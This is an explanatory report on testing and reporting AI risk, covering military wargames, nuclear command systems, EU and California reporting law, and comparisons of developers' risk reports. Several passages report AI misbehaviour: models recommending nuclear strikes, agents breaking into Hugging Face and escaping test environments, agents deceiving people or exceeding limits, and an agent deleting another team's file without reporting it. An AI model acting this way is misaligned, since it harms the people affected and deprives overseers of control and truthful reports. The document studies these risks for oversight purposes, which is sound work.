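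*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model would make catastrophic decisions in military use. Bad results are more useful than good ones because a model that recommends a nuclear strike in an ordinary border dispute has shown that it can do so, and a commander can reject it without knowing exactly how often it would.

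### What a comparable test would hold fixed

Two escalation scores are comparable only if the tests behind them were the same in every way that is known to change the result. On the evidence so far, testers would have to fix at least:

- the model's exact version, settings and instructions
- the language of the prompt and of the model's reasoning
- whether the prompt mentions a test or a game
- the scenarios, countries, opponents and deadlines
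- the number of turns and the actions on offer
- the ladder, its weights and the number of runs

Both models should face the same mixture of deadlines and countries, so that readers can see how much the deadline and the country each matter. In Jensen's scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines, but a test using only one country would not have revealed it.

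Jensen and colleagues also recommend shuffling the options, reporting refusals, and checking whether the list leaves out answers that models would otherwise give. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models picked it 19% of the time, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

Jensen's team has published its scenarios, which lets others check the work. But developers may now train on them, by accident or on purpose, which would make the results less reliable if the test stays the same. One solution would be to publish a few example scenarios and the rules for writing them, and keep the other scenarios secret.

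Even a perfect test of the model would not show how officers respond to its advice. Rivera and colleagues worry that overloaded staff may carry out a model's suggestions with little thought. To test this directly, researchers could give half of a group of officers the model's advice in a simulated crisis, give the other half none, and compare their decisions. If the officers with advice chose a violent option in 30% of crises and the others in 20%, the difference of 10 percentage points would give a minister a measure of the model's influence, which no escalation ladder can provide. Jensen and colleagues call for this kind of research.

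### AI in nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications and procedures that leaders use to receive warning of an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the American system has more than 200 components. Simple forms of AI already help with early-warning sensors, and more advanced forms may later help leaders compare their options.

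AI could make war more or less likely, depending on how it is used. It can process large amounts of satellite and radar data, which might reveal an attack sooner and give leaders more time to think. But if AI helped one country find another's missiles and submarines, the second country might doubt that it could still strike back after being attacked. It might build more weapons, or feel pressure to use the ones it had before it lost them. Much the same ability to interpret satellite images could serve both purposes, and a rival cannot easily tell which one a country intends.

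The memo proposes a standard assessment for AI in the American nuclear system, with three kinds of test. The first is for confabulation, in which a model presents false information with confidence. Public tests for this exist, but the memo recommends using data close to what the system would handle in use, which may be highly secret.

This test would need to report false alarms per year as well as overall accuracy. Suppose a warning system detects 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm once every ten years on average. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 per year. The probability that a given alarm is real is then

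0.001 × 0.999 ÷ (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.1) ≈ 0.01,

or about 1%. An operator who knew only that the system catches 99.9% of attacks might believe almost every alarm, when 99 out of 100 would be false.

The second test is for over-reliance on the system, also called automation bias. Human operators would use the system in conditions as close as possible to real service, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. If rested operators reject 99% of the false alarms in this example, they will accept one about every 1,000 years. If tired operators reject only 80%, they will accept one about every 50 years. A test on rested volunteers would miss this twentyfold increase in risk. Adding a second warning system would help less than it seems if both used the same model, because they would share weaknesses.

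The third test is for security. Specialists would attack the system as an enemy might, for example by corrupting its training data or feeding it deceptive inputs, and watch how the system and its operators responded. Error rates from ordinary use are little help here, because an attacker would choose the worst possible moment to cause a false alarm.

Five American defence and nuclear bodies would write the assessment. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command, which directs the country's nuclear forces, would carry it out. The memo would also give the AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council or one of its committees. The assessment could inform the decisions of the council, whose senior defence and energy officials oversee the nuclear arsenal.

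The three tests cover dangers that the wargames mostly ignore, especially operator fatigue. But the memo does not propose a pass mark, so the council would still have to decide how many false alarms are too many. It also does not propose testing whether a model tends to favour threats and strikes when it suggests options. A decision-support system could be truthful, secure and properly supervised, and still offer a president four ways to attack and one way to negotiate. This hardly matters for a system that only reads sensors, but the assessment of a system that proposes responses ought to include a wargame as well.

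### What governments have promised

Governments have so far focused on who makes the final decision. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In the United States, the defence act for 2025 includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use.

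On 4 December 2026, 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in nuclear command and control. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

These promises are worth having because they rule out the most reckless use of AI, but they would do little to stop a president who personally orders a strike because of a false warning. They are also hard to verify. The Federation of American Scientists points out that countries may have no way to check whether their rivals' weapons are under human control. A published assessment could not prove that they are, and much of the detail would have to stay secret. But governments could at least tell one another what kinds of tests they run and which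 uses of AI they have ruled out.

### Reading the report in time

A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast can take much less. Detecting and confirming the launch uses up part of that time, so a leader may have only minutes to decide, which is too little time to study a risk assessment.

Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons Ahead*, reports a concern raised at a forum on the nuclear ban treaty that AI in defence systems could leave decision-makers even less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis. Earlier warning might give leaders extra minutes, but they will lose those minutes if AI helps the other side act faster. Elbaum and Panter, who are otherwise optimistic, accept that speed can be a weakness in a crisis, because leaders often need to slow events down.

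Readers of such a report therefore have to use it during peacetime to write rules for a crisis. If the tests show that most alarms will be false, a government could forbid commanders to raise the alert level based on one AI system alone, and require confirmation from a sensor that does not depend on the same model. If tired operators accept too many false alarms, the government could shorten their shifts. If a model's advice becomes more aggressive near a deadline, as GPT-5.2's play did in Payne's games, commanders could switch it off once a crisis has a deadline. Leaders and their staff would then need to practise these rules with planted false alarms, and repeat the tests whenever a supplier changed the model.

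## What does the law require developers to report?

The European Union and California legally require frontier developers to report some information, whereas Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports under a policy that it can rewrite. The European duties come from the EU's AI Act, and a code of practice supplies most of the detail. California's come from Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025.

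| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶, with fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| On what | Large-scale harms, including cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, arising in one of three ways |
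| To whom | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | The public; for internal use, the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| When | By release, then at least every six months for the most capable models | By release; for internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| How much is public | A summary, where it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks | A report on each released model, but no assessments of internal use |
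| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The European threshold is 10²⁵ operations (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, 2025), and California's is 10²⁶ (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Both count the arithmetic steps used to train a model, which are easier to measure than how dangerous the model is. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If a model needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations last year and a developer can now match it with a third of that, the new model falls below California's threshold but is just as dangerous. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether the legislature should update the definitions.

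### The European Model Report

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes how a developer can meet its duties under the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. The code had 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, when the AI Office set up a task force for them, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had not signed.

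A signatory has to give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report has to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence among them. A Model Report has to cover cyberattacks, for which Anthropic's Risk Reports have no threat model.

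The company also has to name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This may be the most useful part of the report for an official. If a company argues that its model is safe because the model can't complete long projects unsupervised, the official knows to watch for that ability. The company has to update the report when one of these conditions is met, or when it has other good reasons to think its justification has become much weaker.

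As evidence, the company has to supply all the test results that bear on systemic risk, explain how it ran and scored each test, and compare the scores with human performance where it can. It also has to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full ability. That comparison would have helped a ministry judge the gap in Anthropic's weapons screening, because a temporary failure matters more when the safeguard greatly reduces the risk.

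The AI Office receives at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant test. If the model showed signs of recognising the test in 5% of runs, five samples would have only a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of including at least one such run, while 60 samples would have about a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should whenever the argument for safety depends on a model's behaviour in tests.

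The Model Report also covers future development, which Anthropic's own reports mostly leave out. The developer has to outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how more advanced models may differ, and what new safeguards it plans. It also has to tell the AI Office about changes that could affect the whole field, such as a much more efficient design or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

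A company may remove passages from the AI Office's copy only if national security law requires it to. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it has to send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. Updates have to reach the AI Office within five business days of approval. For the most capable models on the market, the company has to send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is about as safe as a model already judged safe.

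Signatories commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But an internal model such as Anthropic's Model 2 doesn't need a Model Report of its own, so the AI Office would learn about it mainly from what the company wrote about its released models and future plans.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The code requires each signatory to define its own risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on what a model can do. The signatory must also explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method works. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so a signatory whose model has reached the top tier has to add another and say in advance what safeguards that tier would require.

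The required safety margin should allow for the model improving after the assessment, for tests that fail to draw out its full abilities, and for safeguards that someone switches off or gets around. If the risk isn't acceptable, or soon won't be, the company has to act before it proceeds, for example by restricting access, withdrawing the model or adding safeguards. It then has to reassess the risk.

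These rules are much stronger than a duty to publish, but the code doesn't set a level of risk that every company must stay below. Two companies could follow the same procedure carefully and accept very different levels of risk. To challenge one of them, the AI Office would have to argue that the company's criteria were inappropriate, and "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways.

Some companies' safety frameworks contain marginal-risk clauses, which let them change their safeguards if rivals release dangerous models. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office stressed at the signatories' fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

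### Forecasts of the next tier

In its safety framework, a signatory must estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Once the framework is approved, the company has five business days to send the AI Office an unredacted copy.

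Such forecasts could give governments time to prepare, while a Model Report that arrives on the day of release comes too late for that. For example, if a company expects its models to pass a tier for biological weapons in 9 to 18 months, a health ministry can start buying equipment now.

But a minister mostly wants to know when *any* company will pass a given tier, and the code allows companies to draw on joint forecasts and surveys. Suppose three companies each see a 20% chance of passing a tier within a year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one will pass it is 49% (1 − 0.8³). If all three depend on the same technical advance, it could be as low as 20%. A combined forecast therefore needs to include what the companies think progress depends on, as well as their predicted dates.

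The companies also have to forecast the same event. Each one measures from the highest tier its own models have reached, so a company that is behind may be predicting when it will reach a tier that a rival reached last year. The task force of signatories, which the AI Office chairs, would be a good place to agree on a few common questions, such as when a model will first be able to carry out a particular kind of cyberattack without help. The AI Office could publish the median answer without revealing any company's plans.

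### What Californians can read

Under SB 53, every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. The basic report covers details such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue also has to summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all of this in a system card.

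The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill "very light-touch" and says developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law doesn't specify how to assess those risks, so a company could comply by accurately summarising a poor assessment.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and they break the law if they don't follow it. This is a clever way to regulate a field where companies know more than officials do, but it gives companies a reason to promise less. A commitment to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a commitment to test every model for three months.

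Companies may remove material from their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether a redaction was justified.

### What counts as a catastrophe in California

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of three things:

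1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could easily get elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and harm that the model didn't materially contribute to. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

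The law's threshold of fifty people is far below the scale of the global catastrophes in Anthropic's Risk Reports, so in that respect the law covers much more, though it covers less in others. If a model misread medical scans and 60 patients died, none of the three conditions would obviously apply. If a fault killed ten people in each of six hospitals, it would also be unclear whether this was one incident or six. The law also excludes lawful federal activity, which removes most of the military uses in which AI might cause escalation.

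The definition of a reportable incident is narrower still. A "critical safety incident" generally requires that death, injury or a catastrophe has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers must report these incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

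Within months, this definition proved hard to apply to a real incident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack. But according to *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026), the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who chairs the committee that analysed the bill, considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the threshold. For the Hugging Face hack, the answer may depend on whether the agents "deceived" OpenAI and on what the test was for.

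The European code is clearer about hacking. A signatory has to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. In both places the deadline is counted from when the company finds out, so neither would have required Anthropic to look sooner for the break-ins it disclosed in July.

### The confidential summaries

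California has a separate rule for models that developers use internally. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and sends to the office in writing.

An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Legislators removed that requirement, along with one for independent audits starting in 2030, to meet opponents' concerns. The change matters because outsiders know least about internal use. Millions of users can notice problems in a released model, but only the developer's staff can notice them in a model used internally.

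The office has to restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain them through records requests. The law expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. The office's yearly public-safety report, which starts in 2027, will cover only incidents, in anonymous and combined form. It is quite possible that only a handful of emergency officials will read the summaries, and none of the legislators who required them.

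### Fines

A company with €10 billion in yearly turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million for breaking the European rules, based on the limit in Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office can also demand access to a model and require the company to change it or withdraw it from the market.

California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns in less than an hour. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million. A developer can be fined for a missing report, a false statement about catastrophic risk, or a breach of its own framework. But only the state's attorney general can sue, and a false statement is excused if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Bad publicity would probably hurt a large developer more than the fine, but a confidential report can't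 attract much of it.

### New York and the federal government

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the terms Hochul announced, large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also followed California's model, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*.

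Federal law could override much of this. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets California accept federal incident reporting in place of its own, if the federal rules are at least as strict. Developers might then report incidents to the federal government instead of California.

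Congress could adopt California's approach for the whole country. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes this in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that transparency isn't enough. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a first step that mainly produces evidence. The law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and lets government check what they say, which should help legislators write better rules later. The two views are compatible, but the second depends on someone checking what the companies say.

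### Candour and publicity

A confidential report can include information that would be reckless to publish, such as how an attacker could get past a safeguard, and information that a company wants to keep from its rivals, such as when it expects its next big advance. Under the European code, officials are to treat information about future plans as subject to change, so a company has less reason to fear that an honest forecast will later be held against it.

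The idea of reporting to government is older than these laws. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers share safety-critical information with people in government, industry and civil society, which they hoped would help policymakers design better-targeted rules and help developers manage their own risks. The European and Californian rules focus much more on reporting to government than to industry or civil society, and neither requires a company to tell its rivals about a danger that their models may share.

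Few people can find the mistakes in a confidential report. In a rough example with invented numbers, a company's risk report contains a serious error, and each careful reader independently has a 10% chance of spotting it. The company has removed half of the material from the public version, so there is a 50% chance that the public can't see the error.

| Who reads what | Chance that someone spots the error |
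|---|---|
| 3 officials read the full report | 27% |
| 30 outsiders read the public half | 48% |
| Both | 62% |

Real readers share blind spots, so the true figures would be lower, especially for outsiders. Still, reporting to officials and publishing is better than doing only one. The European system comes closest to this, since the AI Office gets a full report and the public gets a summary. But a company has to publish only as much as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary may be too general for anyone to check. For internal use, California requires developers to report only to officials.

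Confidentiality may encourage candour, but it doesn't guarantee it. Its defenders can fairly argue that if companies wrote every report for the press, the reports would contain nothing for outsiders to check. Anthropic publishes its own mistakes, for example, but might stop after a few more bad headlines. Yet a company's lawyers are also likely to worry about what it tells a regulator that can fine it 3% of turnover. Under the code, reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should help, but the code doesn't rule out the AI Office acting on what it learns.

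The AI Office can find out which view is right by comparing the full Model Reports with the public summaries and counting how often companies left out an unfavourable result without a good security reason. It could publish that count without revealing any secrets, and readers would then know how far to trust the summaries.

### What officials have done so far

European developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. During that year, the office received information from developers and held discussions that the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues. These dialogues remain the office's preferred tool. For models released before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*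 (2025).

The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. The requests went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright. They are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said some developers received none because the Commission had already been in close contact with them (interview cited in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

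The clearest public example of officials using developers' reports came in October. The AI Office read what OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their models' break-ins that summer, found it insufficient, and demanded more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story. Virkkunen said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

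It isn't clear whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question, and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree. If it doesn't, the EU's most detailed reporting rules wouldn't apply to the kind of incident that has worried people most this year.

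Staffing may be the tighter limit. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A panel of 60 independent experts advises them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Forty people can read a few long reports closely, but they can't also rerun the tests, follow up on incidents and question 30 companies.

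Much less is public about California. The state has a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, but the web page that links to it, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no count of filings. CalMatters (2025) points out that legislators may see incident reports, though possibly with trade secrets removed. With so few large developers, even the yearly summary may have to be vague to keep them anonymous.

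California's politicians already want the law to go further. On 18 November 2026 the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In December Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. The bill would also require companies to disclose incidents in which they lose control of a model. This disclosure requirement would probably add the most to the state's knowledge of AI risk, because a hack that injures nobody would fall below even the lower threshold.

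## Can reports on different companies be compared?

Readers can seldom compare two developers' risk reports directly, because each developer chooses its own subjects, dates and scale. Outsiders have tried other ways to compare developers. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) covers four companies using one method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' rulebooks against a checklist. Gray Swan runs the same safety tests on models from many developers.

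### What has to match

For a fair comparison, two reports have to agree on six points. Three of the best current sources hardly agree on any of them:

| What must match | Anthropic's August Risk Report | METR's industry report | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | One company, with some internal models | Four companies, with their best internal models | Released models, one at a time |
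| Date | 15 July 2026 | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Varies by model |
| Threats | Misalignment, automated research, chemical and biological weapons | AI agents running without permission | Nine areas, from biological misuse to bias |
| Tests | Anthropic's choice | METR's choice, plus companies' own information | Gray Swan's 17 benchmarks |
| Scale | Words such as "low" | One verdict in words on all four companies | Percentages |
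| Withheld | Passages that Anthropic redacted | Details that companies redacted | The test questions |

Comparing reports that cover different things can penalise the more open company. Anthropic's August report covers the unreleased Model 2. If a rival has a similar internal model but publishes only system cards for its released models, Anthropic will look more dangerous because it disclosed more.

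Reports published on the same day can describe a company at different times, which is easy to overlook. On 5 November 2026 METR published two documents about automated research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses the models Anthropic had on 15 July, whereas METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the company three months later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in between. Comparing the first document with a rival's autumn report would give the rival several extra months of progress.

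Two reports may use the same word for different threats. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for global disasters, while California law also applies it to events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Suppose Anthropic calls its catastrophic risk "low" and a rival using California's definition calls its own "moderate". The rival could still be the safer company, because disasters that kill 60 people are much more likely than global ones.

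Tests have the same problem. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. The institute uses an AI monitor to find such cases and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. NIST, the American standards agency, searched old test records for cheating and cautions that its figures show what its tool detected, not how any model behaves in absolute terms. If one monitor catches 60% of cheats and another catches 95%, a model that cheats in 10% of runs will appear to cheat in 6% of runs with the first and 9.5% with the second.

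Even reports from the same company may not be comparable. Between February and August, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for new kinds of weapons, as well as its rules on coverage dates and redactions. It lists these changes at the front of the August report.

Differences in what companies withhold are the hardest to allow for. METR worked under three different sets of terms within six months. The companies in its industry report had no right to approve publication. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it redacted nothing. For the November assessment, Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A reader who found the November conclusions poorly supported might blame METR for leaving out evidence that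 Anthropic had redacted.

### One method for four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's industry report, published in May 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. METR says the process gave it more direct access to non-public information than previous outside evaluations had.

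METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public details METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

The public report is about a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR organised the evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). This breakdown helps with comparison because a rogue deployment needs all three. Two companies could have equally capable models that differ in motive or opportunity, and a single grade such as "low" would hide that difference.

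METR's *Progress Report* (2026) assessed AI agents' capabilities using information from the companies, six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. When the work was easy to check, the agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

To assess motive, METR gathered incidents from system cards, private company reports and its own tests. It graded each incident by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond the user's intentions and by what it had done to avoid detection. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

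METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make them highly robust.

That verdict is about the four companies together. METR tried not to invite comparisons between them on capability or safety, so readers can't rank the four from its report, even though it assessed them all in the same way. A minister can learn something about the industry from the report, but it won't help a hospital choose between Google and OpenAI.

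METR had a practical reason for this. Taking part was voluntary, and a company could leave silently at any time before it approved the release of its information. A company that expected to come last in a ranking would have had a strong reason to leave. Suppose a larger scheme had 20 companies, and five of them (25%) had alarming results. If four of those five left, the published report would cover 16 companies, and only one of them (about 6%) would have alarming results. With four participants the distortion is probably smaller, but readers still can't tell whether a fifth company started and left.

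Companies could also redact or anonymise details about themselves. METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it admits was subjective. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and says that its need for good working relationships affected some of its decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and any bias from these compromises presumably made the report milder.

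The method is better suited to comparing one year with the next. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says its work should inform governments' tracking of risk as well as companies' risk management. A verdict on the whole industry is quite useful for tracking if someone repeats the exercise with the same companies and questions. METR also considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risk than the usual assessment of one model at release.

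METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026 but had not published one by 5 December. This matters because the first round's verdict is now nearly nine months out of date, and METR had expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR has recently studied one company, Anthropic, in more depth instead. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. More access should make each assessment more reliable, but if every developer hires its own evaluators and agrees its own terms with them, the results may become harder to compare. A few questions common to all assessments, with the same rules on redaction, would prevent much of this problem.

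### Scoring the rulebooks

Anyone can score a public document without the company's permission, so no company can quietly drop out of a comparison. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the safety frameworks of twelve developers. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they published the quotations they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. A company that disputes a score can therefore point to the sentence it thinks they misread.

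Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best developer on every criterion. For example, if one company scores 80% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 0% and 80%, each averages 40% but the peer ceiling is 80%. The peer ceiling for the twelve real companies was 54%.

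| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The ceiling is probably more useful to a company director than the ranking. At least one developer has already made each commitment included in it, so a director can ask why their own company hasn't, and managers can't easily reply that it's impossible.

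The widest gap is in governance, which in this assessment covers audits, board oversight, and who can make and challenge decisions. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy much of this from other industries, whereas analysing AI risk may need methods that researchers are still developing. Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit. Judging by those seven frameworks, directors would have to rely on what managers chose to tell them, with no internal auditor to check it.

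The study also helps explain why risk reports are hard to compare. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and their thresholds often use words that nobody can measure, such as "severe".

But a high score does not mean a company is safe. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not its quality, and that companies may not do what they have written. A careful company with a vague document would score badly. The score also does not account for how dangerous a company's models are. A developer of weak models might reasonably write a shorter framework than a developer of the strongest ones.

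The choice of criteria also affects how companies rank, and some of the researchers had helped write the standard they applied. Changing the weights alone can reverse a ranking. A company that scores 70% for governance and 10% for analysis averages 40% if the two parts count equally, which puts it ahead of a company that scores 30% for both. If analysis counts three times as much as governance, the first company's average falls to 25%, and it ranks below the second.

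Scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic adopted the third version of its policy two months after the study appeared, so its score of 34% applies to a version it no longer uses. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. Readers can still use old scores to check whether a new version is weaker.

### One test for every model

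Gray Swan tests the models themselves, so its results are closer to the actual danger than any score for a document. Its cheating benchmark measures how often an agent takes a forbidden or self-defeating shortcut in an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was told to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

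The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. These are the results for nine of the 20 models it has tested:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
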